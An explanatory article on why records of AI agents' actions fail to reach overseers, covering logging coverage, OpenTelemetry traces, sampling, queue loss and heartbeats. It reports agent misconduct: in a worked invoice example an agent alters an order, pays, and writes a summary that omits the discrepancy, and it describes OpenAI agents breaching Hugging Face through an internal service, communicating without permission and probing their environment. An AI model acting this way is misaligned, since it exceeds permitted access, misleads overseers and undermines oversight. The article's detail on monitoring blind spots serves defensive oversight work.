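# Monitoring and logging failures in multi-step AI agent deployments

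## How a record of an agent's actions reaches an overseer

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until the task is finished or something stops it. Such agents now edit databases, run code, send email and make payments, sometimes for hours. The people responsible for them rarely watch this happen and instead rely on records: logs, live feeds, alerts and the reasoning text that many models write before they act. A monitoring or logging failure is a fault that keeps a usable record of an action from reaching someone who could still act on it.

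Regulators have begun to assume that such records exist and that someone reads them. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that there is no mature way yet to oversee agents in the numbers that firms are deploying. They also report that the share of agents' tools that act directly on something (editing files, running code, moving money) rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

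### A run of ten steps

A small printing firm might ask an agent to compare October's supplier invoices with the firm's purchase orders and bank payments, correct clerical errors, and pay what the firm owes. Everything the agent does on that job, from when it starts to when it stops, is a run, which researchers also call a trajectory. Each turn of the agent's loop is a step, which consists of a call to the model and the resulting action.

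The model can only produce text. To open a file or move money, it writes a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as the order database, the mailbox or the bank. A program called the harness passes the model its context and executes its tool calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes the harness as the layer that supplies control logic, constraints, observability and feedback around the model. In the paper's example of an agent adding a feature to a large code repository, the harness orders the steps, checks the outputs and handles failures. The harness usually writes the log as well, so the program that carries out an action is often the only one that records it.

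For the printing firm, the log might look like this:

| Step | Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | List the files in the October invoice folder | Two invoices |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Read invoice 1041 | Harlow Paper, £1,200, order 77 |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Look up order 77 | £1,200 |
| 4 | 09:14:12 | Search bank payments to Harlow Paper | £1,200 paid on 9 October |
| 5 | 09:14:16 | Read invoice 1042 | Brandt Inks, £4,860, order 78 |
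| 6 | 09:14:20 | Look up order 78 | £4,680 |
| 7 | 09:14:25 | Search the mailbox for "Brandt order 78" | No messages |
| 8 | 09:14:31 | Change the amount of order 78 to £4,860 | Saved |
| 9 | 09:14:52 | Pay Brandt Inks £4,860 | Accepted |
| 10 | 09:15:01 | Write a summary for the bookkeeper | "Two invoices reconciled, one paid" |

The invoice was for £180 more than the firm had ordered. The agent found no message explaining the difference, and at step 8 it changed the order to match the invoice, then paid. The order database now matches the bank's records, and the bookkeeper's summary omits the discrepancy. Unless the database keeps old versions, the original figure remains only in the log, in the result of step 6. A fuller log would also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. Before step 8, that text might have been a remark about transposed digits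 in the order, which would have shown a reader that the agent had treated a guess as fact.

### From action to intervention in eight links

Someone at the firm can stop the payment only if information about step 8 passes through eight links, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Recording: the harness writes an entry for the action. It fails if the action takes a route for which nobody set up logging.
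2. Collection: a small program on the same machine picks up the entry. It fails if that program has crashed or is watching the wrong file.
3. Sending: the entry travels to another machine while the agent is still running, as telemetry. It fails if the connection drops and the waiting entries overflow their buffer.
4. Storage: a log store writes the entry to disk and keeps it. It fails if the store rejects the entry's format or deletes it too soon.
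5. Interpretation: a monitor, which may be a program, a model or a person, works out what the entry means. It fails if the monitor sees a routine edit to an order and never compares it with step 6.
6. Alerting: the monitor notifies someone. It fails if the threshold stands at £500 and the discrepancy is £180.
7. Judgement: a person reads the alert and decides what to do. It fails if the alert lies under two hundred others, or if its reader does not know what order 78 was.
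8. Stopping: the decision reaches the running process and ends it. It fails if the command closes the agent's window and leaves the queued payment to go through.

A monitor often needs more than single log entries to interpret an agent's actions. A trace joins the records of one task in causal order, and each timed piece of work in it is called a span. With a trace, the monitor can see, for example, that an edit at step 8 followed a lookup that had returned a different figure.

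A record reaches the overseer only if all eight links work, so small failure rates add up. If the links fail independently and link *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ, the whole path works with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. If each link works 99% of the time, the path works about 92% of the time; at 95% each, it works about 66% of the time. Real links do not fail independently. A machine that runs out of disk space may stop recording, collection and sending together. Because of shared faults like this, the product underestimates how often the path works on average, but a single ordinary fault can also leave the overseer with no records at all.

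Delay matters as much as loss. The path prevents harm only if *d*₁ + … + *d*₈ < *T*, where *d*₁ to *d*₈ are the times the eight links take and *T* is the time between the action and irreversible harm. In the invoice run, *T* is the 21 seconds between the altered order and the payment. A firm that uploads its logs every night may lose no entries and still not learn of the payment until the next morning. A record can also arrive promptly without anyone understanding it until the damage is done. The intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, demonstrated this danger in July 2026. A monitoring gap is any period, or any class of actions, for which no monitor receives a usable record in time to act on it, so a gap can cover every action in a run even when the log is complete.

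### Logging, monitoring, auditability and the power to intervene

Four properties are easy to confuse because a well-built system has all of them. Logging means a record exists. Monitoring means a person or program reads the record in time. Auditability means people can later answer questions from the remaining evidence. The power to intervene means a decision to stop the agent actually stops it. The printing firm could have any one of these without the other three.

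Suppose an agent's harness writes one line for each tool call, with the time and the tool's name, to a file that nobody opens, and the firm cannot halt a run. The firm is then only logging the agent's actions. An accountant who later finds the file learns that the agent called the order database at 09:14:31, but not which order it changed or what the change was. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a log records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but the action cannot be recovered from it.

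If the bookkeeper instead has only monitoring, she gets a view-only screen that shows every tool call live, with the amounts, but saves nothing. She sees the order change and knows at once that it is wrong, but she cannot halt the run, and a week later she cannot prove what she saw.

Suppose a firm has a switch that always cuts its agent off from the bank, but no log or screen to show what the agent is doing. The firm can intervene, but nobody has a reason to press the switch at 09:14:31 rather than at any other moment.

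Auditability is hard to isolate because an audit needs some kind of evidence, but that evidence need not come from a log of the agent's actions. If the order database keeps every earlier version of each row together with the account that changed it, and the bank keeps its statements, an accountant can establish in December that the agent's account raised order 78 by £180 shortly before the payment went out. The accountant can do this even if the harness logged nothing, no one was watching, and no one could have intervened. Nian and colleagues also report experiments in which they could partly recover information about who was responsible even where conventional logs were missing. From old versions of a row, the accountant could learn what changed, but not that the agent had first searched the mailbox and found nothing.

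Nian and colleagues also distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal: being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. Auditing is reconstructing what happened. Auditability is the property of the system that makes both possible, and they divide it into five conditions, only one of which is a recoverable record of each action.

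Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that restricting an agent makes monitoring it unnecessary. They answer that constraints depend on somebody predicting the failures, so monitoring is needed for the failures nobody predicted. This is right up to a point, but it understates what constraints can do. To set a cap of £1,000 on unapproved payments, a firm need only decide how much money it can afford to lose, not foresee how an agent might go wrong. That cap would have held back the Brandt Inks payment, but it would not have revealed the altered order.

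### Why long runs strain the path

A bookkeeper could read the whole invoice log in a minute. Most of the difficulty begins with longer runs, and it is hard to say how long runs have become. The most frequently quoted figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer.

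METR has since published revised results, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added far longer tasks to the suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time deserves more trust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons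 by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a 16-hour estimate could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours.

None of these numbers measures how long a run takes. METR notes that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, does report clock time. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task, against roughly 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This speed does not make oversight easier, because a faster agent also leaves less time between actions, which shrinks *T*.

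A more basic doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real research work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts the figure upward, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for the same success rate. Naam's argument against forecasts of rapid progress has force, but it shouldn't reassure an overseer, because people give agents long tasks whether or not the agents are reliable at them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Runs on longer tasks are more likely to contain something a person should have seen.

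Longer runs are also more likely to have incomplete logs. If a harness fails to record one action in a thousand, the log of a ten-step run has about a 1% chance of missing at least one action, and the log of a 5,000-step run has a chance above 99%.

The length of the record is another obstacle. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by people with early access to the model, claims that a single agent thread stays coherent over billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one billion tokens would take 50,000 hours to read. Token counts often include text that the model rereads at every step, so there may be far less distinct material, but under any reasonable assumption it would still be too much for one person to read.

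Machines therefore have to do most of the reading, and that costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that take on its new clients, and they judge the cost of keeping and processing it all impractical. The data would also be scattered among companies that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less and monitoring the riskiest deployments most closely. They cite network engineers, who may log one packet in every thousand, and Anthropic's classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations. Anthropic cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. Sampling suits an attack made up of many packets, but the invoice run had only one entry that mattered, and a one-in-a-thousand sample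 would almost certainly have missed it. A light check would have passed it too, unless the check compared the edit with the lookup two steps before.

The person at the seventh link is the scarcest resource on the path. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports from OpenAI's data that daily agent work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen. A researcher who gave up all other work to watch agents for eight hours a day would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent activity.

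## Actions that leave no record

Recording is the first of the eight links, and it can fail without any outward sign, because a log contains nothing about the actions missing from it. Coverage measures this kind of failure. It is the share of an agent's effects on the world that produce a usable record:

coverage = effects with a usable record ÷ all effects

An effect is any change outside the model, such as an edited database row, a payment, a sent message or a file uploaded to another company's server. A record is usable if a reader can tell from it what changed. This standard is stricter than the one Nian and colleagues use when they write that a log covers an action. The printing firm's invoice run had three effects: the altered order, the payment and the bookkeeper's summary. The other seven steps only read information. If the log had an entry for every step but left out the contents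 of step 8, its coverage would be two thirds.

To calculate coverage, the share of an agent's actions that appear in the log, a firm needs a separate count of those actions, because the log omits the ones it failed to record. For example, if the order database attributes 300 changes in October to the agent's account and the harness log contains 240 of them, the log covered 80% of the agent's changes to that database. This comparison does not measure coverage of the agent's emails or payments.

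Surveys that ask firms whether they monitor their agents cannot measure coverage, because a firm that keeps records of one run in ten can answer yes as truthfully as one that records every tool call. Survey figures from companies that sell monitoring software should be read as vendor claims.

### Four ways to lose coverage

Some of the tools an agent uses have no instrumentation, which is the code that writes a record when something happens. The printing firm's developer might log calls to the order database, the mailbox and the bank, and later give the agent a web browser. If nobody adds logging to the browser, an order the agent places on a supplier's website leaves no record at the firm.

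A firm that uses sampling instruments everything but deliberately keeps the records of only some runs, usually to save money. It loses the other records completely but knows what proportion it is losing, which it cannot know when it has forgotten to instrument a browser.

Truncation cuts part of a log entry because it is long, and redaction removes part because it is sensitive, but the entry itself remains. If the logging software masks all sums of money to protect suppliers' data, the invoice log still has ten entries in the right order, but it no longer shows the £4,680 that the agent found at step 6 or the £4,860 that it wrote at step 8, so nobody can see that the two amounts differ.

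Even complete records disappear once they expire. If a log store deletes entries after 60 days, an accountant who checks in January will find no entries from October.

These losses multiply. Let *i* be the share of effects on instrumented surfaces, *s* the share of those that survive sampling, *c* the share of those whose contents remain usable, and *r* the share of those that the store still holds. Coverage is then *i* × *s* × *c* × *r*. With *i* = 90%, *s* = 10%, *c* = 80% and *r* = 100%, coverage is 7.2%. Instrumenting the remaining surfaces would raise it only to 8%, while ending the sampling would raise it to 72%. However, this calculation weights all effects equally, and the uninstrumented 10% may include actions in a browser that stores the company's card details.

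### Three places to put the recorder

Most agent logs come from a software development kit (SDK), a library that developers build into the harness. The SDK records each model call or tool call that passes through it. A firm can instead record tool calls at a gateway, a separate server that every call must pass through to reach the tool. Another option is to use sensors in the operating system or network, which record when any program starts, changes a file or opens a connection.

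A background script is a hard test for all three. An agent uses its shell tool to start a script, and the tool immediately reports that the script is running. Over the next ten minutes, the script makes 500 network requests, each uploading one invoice to an outside accounting service.

The SDK writes a single span for the script's launch, perhaps a fifth of a second long and marked as successful, which closes before most of the uploads begin. The log therefore covers 100% of the steps but only one of the 501 effects, the launch itself, or about 0.2%. Recording the tool's arguments helps only if the command contains the full script. If the agent saved the script to a file ten steps earlier, the arguments contain only the file name.

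A gateway also records only one call, because the script contacts the accounting service directly and makes no further tool calls. If the firm blocks all outgoing traffic that bypasses the gateway, the gateway records all 500 requests. This works only if there is no other route out. In the incident that ended at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents without direct internet access had reached the internet through a shared internal service meant for installing software.

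Operating-system sensors capture much more. They can record the script's launch, the program that launched it, and the 500 connections with their times and addresses. They usually don't show what the uploads contained or why the agent made them, and someone has to match the script's process number to a step in the agent's log. A network sensor outside the machine records less. If twenty agents share the machine, it may record only the machine's address, not which agent made each connection.

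The ranking reverses for the payment to Brandt Inks:

| Recorder | Script that uploads 500 invoices | Payment of £4,860 |
|---|---|---|
| SDK in the harness | One successful step | Amount and payee, if the firm has turned on content capture |
| Gateway for tool calls | One call, or all 500 requests if all traffic must pass through it | Amount and payee |
| Operating-system or network sensors | 500 connections, without their purpose | One encrypted connection to the bank, much like a balance check |

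A firm therefore needs at least two recorders to cover both cases. Some tools also run on the model provider's servers, where the firm has no sensors and depends on what the provider reports. OpenAI is now combining recording points in its research environment by adding sensors on individual machines and a common baseline of monitoring for network activity, access permissions and the systems that manage its computing clusters.

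### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot to show a typical trace in its walkthrough *Inside the LLM Call*. One question to the assistant produces a tree of spans. The top span, `invoke_agent`, represents the whole job. Below it, each call to the model has a `chat` span and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span. The spans record details such as the model's name, the token count and how long each operation took.

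Tool spans, the trace records of an agent's tool calls, contain little detail by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one field in every tool span, the name of the operation, and recommends the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments the agent passed to the tool and the result it got back are recorded only if the user turns them on, and both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The model's instructions, messages and outputs are also off by default and carry the same warning.

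Under these defaults, step 8 of the invoice run might become an `execute_tool` span with the order-editing tool's name, a timestamp of 09:14:31, a duration of 0.3 seconds and no error. The span would omit both the old and new amounts, and the payment span would omit the payee. The trace would contain spans for all ten steps but no usable record of any of the three effects.

OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for this: content is expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and the engineers who need timing data may have no right to read customers' messages. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the project recommends storing content separately, under its own access controls, with references to it on the spans. It suggests recording content directly on spans mainly where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in pre-release testing. Even then,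 some content may be lost, because the software may have an option to truncate long messages and log stores often limit the size of a field.

The conventions also depend on developers, who are supposed to add spans by hand for any tool that the automatic instrumentation does not cover. The printing firm's developer forgot to do this for the browser. No span records what a background script does after its tool call returns, unless the script has its own instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for the number of reasoning tokens a model used, but Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that agent spans do not expose the model's private reasoning.

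The format is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the conventions now have their own repository and that the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, a company that sells an AI gateway, dates the move to June 2026. As of 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release.

Alerts can fail when field names change. The field that identifies the model's provider used to be `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specified that existing software should keep emitting its old version of the conventions by default, so that an update would not break anything. Two agents at one firm can therefore report the same fact under different names, and an alert that searches for one name will miss any agent that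 uses the other.

### Recording what the model was given

A list of tool calls, even with full arguments, omits most of what shaped them. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes a fuller record. His framework, TRACE, runs experiments on agents inside Pi, an open-source harness, and logs each run through an extension that the agent cannot see. The log contains:

- the system prompt and the complete context assembled before each model call;
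- the exact request that the harness sent to the model's provider;
- every tool definition and tool call;
- each memory about the user, including how the harness selected it, worded it, inserted it and changed it;
- every change to files in the agent's workspace.

TRACE also records both the model that the researcher requested and the model that the provider reports having used, since these can differ.

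Hagar's own experiment shows why the context matters. He asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, 3,000 times in all, and gave every model the same ten search results for each question. In some trials he inserted a hidden message just before the question, containing a one-sentence memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher. That publisher then appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A log of tool calls alone would show the same search and results in both kinds of trial and would not explain why the answers differed.

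TRACE would preserve the background script's text if the agent wrote it in the workspace, so a reader could work out that the script was going to upload 500 invoices. It would not confirm that the uploads happened. Hagar's experiment did not test this because his tools returned fixed results and never touched the network. TRACE is also a research harness, and a firm that uses a commercial agent may have no access to the assembled context.

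In long runs, a trace can also miss the loss of a user's instructions. When an agent's context fills up, the harness replaces older text with a summary, a process known as compaction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that many failures occur during transfers like this, when the harness moves information between the model's context, its history, its long-term memory and the outside world. They cite a test suite on which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set. If the bookkeeper began the job by telling the agent never to alter an order, a summary dropped that sentence, and the agent then edited an order, a conventional trace would record the edit but not the loss of the instruction.

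Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every such transfer, including which constraints went into a summary and which came out. They tested the design on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, and report that it caught violations that logs of tool calls missed. Simple checks such as comparing identifiers took microseconds. Checking whether a paraphrased constraint still means the same thing requires another model call, which costs more and can also go wrong.

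### Sampling, and what it costs to keep everything

Sampling works well for estimating averages. If a firm keeps the logs of 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of 10,000 in a month, and 2% of those 1,000 failed, it can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is between about 1% and 3%. The other 9,000 logs would add little to that estimate.

Keeping a random sample of runs is a poor way to find out what happened on a particular occasion. Suppose one run changes a supplier's bank details on Monday, a second approves the supplier's invoice on Tuesday and a third pays it on Wednesday. If the firm keeps 10% of runs at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of keeping all three, a 72.9% chance of keeping none and a 27% chance of keeping one or two. Keeping one or two may be worse than keeping none, because each run looks ordinary alone. The firm could raise the chance of keeping all three to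 one in ten by sampling 10% of suppliers instead and keeping every run that involves them. This requires all three runs to carry the same supplier identifier.

Choosing which runs are interesting enough to record is difficult. If the software chooses when a span begins, it can base the choice on the type of operation and perhaps the name of the tool, but not on whether the call will fail. If it chooses after the run ends, it has to hold the entire run until then, which removes part of the saving when a run lasts several hours.

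The argument for sampling is based on cost, as in Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, and cost depends heavily on what a firm stores. A run of 5,000 steps might add 1,000 tokens at each step, using a model with a 200,000-token context window. A harness that saves the complete context before every model call, as TRACE does, would store about 980 million tokens for that run, or nearly four gigabytes at four bytes per token. Almost all of that would be repetition, because the run produces only five million tokens of distinct text, about 20 megabytes. A 500-byte record of each step would take 2.5 megabytes in total.

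Firms can answer the cost argument by keeping a short record of every step and sampling only the contents. Shah and Kathrotia's records follow this pattern, with identifiers, pointers to full text in a separate store, and hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text that change if the text changes. With an identifier for order 78 and a time, the printing firm's accountant would know which old version of the order to look for, even if the firm had deleted the contents of step 8. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, which allow for a similar split, software that uploads content to separate storage should do so whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A firm that relies on this needs an index elsewhere, because discarding a span also discards its reference to the content.

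A hash can confirm that a copy of a deleted text is genuine, but it cannot restore the text. Hashing also fails to hide short values, because anyone with the hash of an amount below £10,000 could hash all one million possible amounts, counted in pence, and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, for fixed identifiers, and access controls or encryption for full text such as tool arguments.

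Given the storage figures, most firms would find it hard to justify keeping only a sample of all text records, at least where agents don't work with hours of screen images. Those figures don't include the cost of having a model or a person read everything. A firm can reasonably read only a sample, provided it keeps enough of the rest to go back to.

### Gaps across whole platforms and workloads

Sometimes the platform itself lacks monitoring tools. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, Fetch.ai's agent-hosting service, which had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. They list eight gaps in observability: the platform had no tracing, cost tracking, live log feed, searchable archive, performance metrics, analysis of behaviour across interactions, way to compare versions of an agent, or alerts on unusual behaviour.

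Developers could fetch a log on request, but it held only the most recent entries. If the log held 1,000 lines and a busy agent wrote ten lines a second, a program would have to fetch it at least every 100 seconds to avoid losing any. Fetching was quick enough, at about a quarter of a second on average in Dey and Viradecha's test, but somebody had to build that program and keep it running. The useful entries came from the developer's own code, so an action the developer had not thought to log might never appear.

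Dey and Viradecha rate the gaps by how much they hold back commercial use, with missing cost tracking as high severity and the missing archive and permanent audit trail as medium. An overseer would rank the missing audit trail as more serious than the missing cost tracking, because a developer can reconstruct costs from bills but cannot recover an expired log. Their findings cover one platform at one time, and they warn that it was changing quickly.

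Large AI companies can also have such gaps, even around their most dangerous activity. In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically focused on its internal coding agents "rather than research workloads". The intrusion came from research workloads, specifically tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for those tests to measure the models' full abilities.

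At least some of this reasoning was recorded. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the main model and counted how often agents had communicated without permission. No monitor was reading that text at the time. Extending a monitor to text that a company already stores is much easier than adding logging to a part of the system that has never had it.

OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload where a model has access to tools. By the time of its report, it had extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations for its frontier models, alongside internal coding. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the intrusion in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the system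 would handle behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

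## Records lost between the agent and the log store

After the harness records an action, the record can still be lost on its way to the log store, where others can read it. With OpenTelemetry's software, the record usually waits in two queues. The SDK inside the harness keeps finished spans in memory and sends them in batches to a collector, a separate program on the same machine or a nearby one. The collector queues them again and sends them over the network to the log store.

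Records take time to reach the log store even when nothing fails. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets a default delay of up to five seconds between batches. In the invoice run, that delay could take up almost a quarter of the 21 seconds between the altered order and the payment.

The SDK also sends only finished spans. If a shell command runs for an hour, its span stays in the harness until the command ends. The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run, so it is sent last. If the harness crashes first, the unfinished spans are lost. *Visibility Challenge*, a proposal posted on GitHub, would add a component that periodically exports incomplete spans from long operations. It does not settle how often to send them or how to detect that an operation has ended.

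### What happens when the link drops

Suppose the connection between the collector and the log store fails at noon. By default, according to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the collector then goes through these stages:

1. It keeps the batches it cannot send in a queue in its own memory.
2. It tries each batch again after a pause. *exporterhelper* (2025), the documentation for the component that does this, gives a first pause of five seconds and a maximum of 30.
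3. After five minutes of failed attempts on a batch, it gives up and deletes the batch, so the oldest records go first.
4. If the queue reaches 1,000 batches, it rejects new ones.

If the collector itself crashes during the outage, everything in the queue is gone.

Batches vary in size, so a limit of 1,000 batches doesn't cap memory use at a known amount. A firm can set the limit in bytes instead. Suppose a machine with several agents produces 50 events a second at 20 KB each, or 1 MB a second. A 512 MB buffer would fill in about eight and a half minutes. But with the default retry limit, the collector would start deleting its oldest records after five minutes, when the buffer was less than 60% full. A firm that enlarges the buffer therefore has to raise the retry limit too.

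If the firm removes the retry limit and the outage lasts 20 minutes, the agents produce 60,000 events and the buffer has room for 25,600. The result depends on what the software does when the buffer is full:

| Policy | What survives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Discard new records | The first 8.5 minutes | The overseer can see how the outage began, but not what the agents did later |
| Discard old records | The last 8.5 minutes | The overseer can see the agents' latest actions, but not what led to them |
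| Block the sender | Everything the agents did | The agents wait for about 11.5 minutes |

In the invoice run, discarding new records might lose the record of the payment, and discarding old ones might lose the lookup that returned £4,680. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent mostly needs the newest records, while an investigator needs both the oldest and the newest.

Blocking avoids the choice only if every queue on the path blocks. The collector's blocking option is off by default. If a firm turns it on but leaves the SDK's settings unchanged, the SDK's queue of 2,048 spans fills in about 41 seconds at 50 events a second, and the SDK then drops spans. The Go SDK also has a blocking option, but OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* warns that it can severely affect an application's performance. Whether an agent should keep running without its telemetry link is a separate design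 decision.

The drop policy can differ between two agents at the same firm. When its queue is full, OpenTelemetry's Go SDK discards the newest span, whereas the Ruby SDK discards the oldest. If the firm has agents in both languages, an outage can leave it without the later spans from its Go agents and the earlier spans from its Ruby agents. Version 1.31 of the Go SDK reports the number of discarded spans only in a debugging message, so the firm may not learn that it lost anything.

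A better remedy is to keep the collector's queue on disk, where it survives a crash. At 1 MB a second, a full day's outage would take 86.4 GB of disk space, which most firms whose agents can move money can afford. The retry and queue limits still apply, and the disk can fill up or fail. For the most critical records, OpenTelemetry suggests a dedicated message queue such as Kafka, which holds records until the store can take them but is another system to run.

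Queues also fill without an outright failure. Elastic, which sells a log store, says the most common cause of persistent export failures is a store too small for the incoming volume. It also warns that its own distribution of the collector has the sending queue off by default, at least in some versions, and ignores any other queue settings until someone turns the queue on.

### Acknowledgements that cover one hop

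A harness can receive confirmation of a record that never reaches the store. Under OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, each acknowledgement covers only one sender and one receiver. Once the collector accepts a batch, the SDK can discard its copy, even though the collector may still lose the batch. The specification does not define delivery guarantees for the whole route.

A receiver may also permanently reject a batch, for example because it is too large, and the sender must then drop it. Receivers that use gRPC, one of the protocol's two transports, typically reject messages above 4 MiB (about 4.2 MB), although the specification recommends a limit of 64 MiB. If a single harness produced all 50 events a second in the example above, five seconds of events would total 5 MB, and the receiver could reject every batch even if the network had no faults. Batches with long tool arguments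 and results are the most likely to exceed the limit, so a firm that turns on content capture to record more detail may lose more records.

A trace usually shows no sign that records have been lost. On the agent platform of Redpanda, a data-streaming company, a self-managed agent's transcript contains only the spans the agent has exported, according to Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference*. A gateway counts tokens and spending separately, so an overseer can check the transcript against it. If the gateway counted 40 model calls and the transcript contains 31, nine are missing from the transcript.

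### Small losses and long gaps

If each of a run's *n* records arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them arrive with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999, a run with 1,000 records has a complete log only about 37% of the time. For 99% of such runs to have complete logs, the loss rate could be no more than about one record in 100,000.

In practice, losses are rarely independent, because an outage removes consecutive steps. If 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each lose 0.1% of their million records independently, about 37% of the runs have complete records. If the same number of records is lost in 20 outages of 50 consecutive records each, roughly 20 runs are damaged and about 98% are complete.

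The damaged runs are much harder to reconstruct, though. When one record is missing, a reader can often work out what happened from the records on either side. A gap of fifty steps is five times as long as the entire invoice run. A dashboard would show 99.9% delivery in both cases, so the length of the longest gap is worth reporting too.

### Gaps that coincide with trouble

Outages may also be related to what the agent is doing. A network fault that cuts off the log store may also cut off the agent's search tool, the mailbox or the order database. The overseer then cannot monitor the agent while it is without its usual means of doing the task.

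There is some evidence that agents behave differently when the tools or internet access they expect are missing or faulty. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, particularly often under those conditions. Tasks that agents could not solve seem to have had a similar effect. In the cybersecurity test behind the intrusion, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

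If an agent is more likely to probe its environment when its telemetry link is down, the log store will lack a larger share of the probing records than of all records. Suppose the link is down for 1% of the agent's steps, and the agent is five times as likely to probe during those steps as at other times. The store then lacks 1% of all records but about 4.8% of the records of probing. If the agent is twenty times as likely to probe, the store lacks about 17% of them.

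OpenAI's finding does not establish any such ratio, because it concerns models in training, where probing sometimes earned a reward, and missing tools rather than missing telemetry. An agent that loses only its telemetry link may not notice, and would then have no new reason to probe. The setting matters too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Still, an overseer should not assume that missing steps resemble the recorded ones, especially if the agent's tools failed at the same time.

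### Telling a silent agent from an idle one

When records stop arriving, the agent may be idle, or it may be working while its records pile up in a queue. Sequence numbers and heartbeats help distinguish these cases. The harness numbers the records in order, so if record 415 follows record 412, two are missing or late. The loss of the latest records can't be detected from sequence numbers alone, because no later record arrives to show the gap. A heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals, can make this loss detectable if it includes the number of the last record written.

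Suppose the last record in the store is number 412:

| Heartbeat | Last record written, according to the heartbeat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 412 | The agent is idle or in the middle of a long action |
| Arrives | 430 | The link works, but 18 records are late or lost |
| Stops | Unknown | The harness, the machine or the link has failed |

In the last case, the lack of new records does not show whether the agent is still acting. The monitor needs another source of information, such as a check of the agent's machine over a different network.

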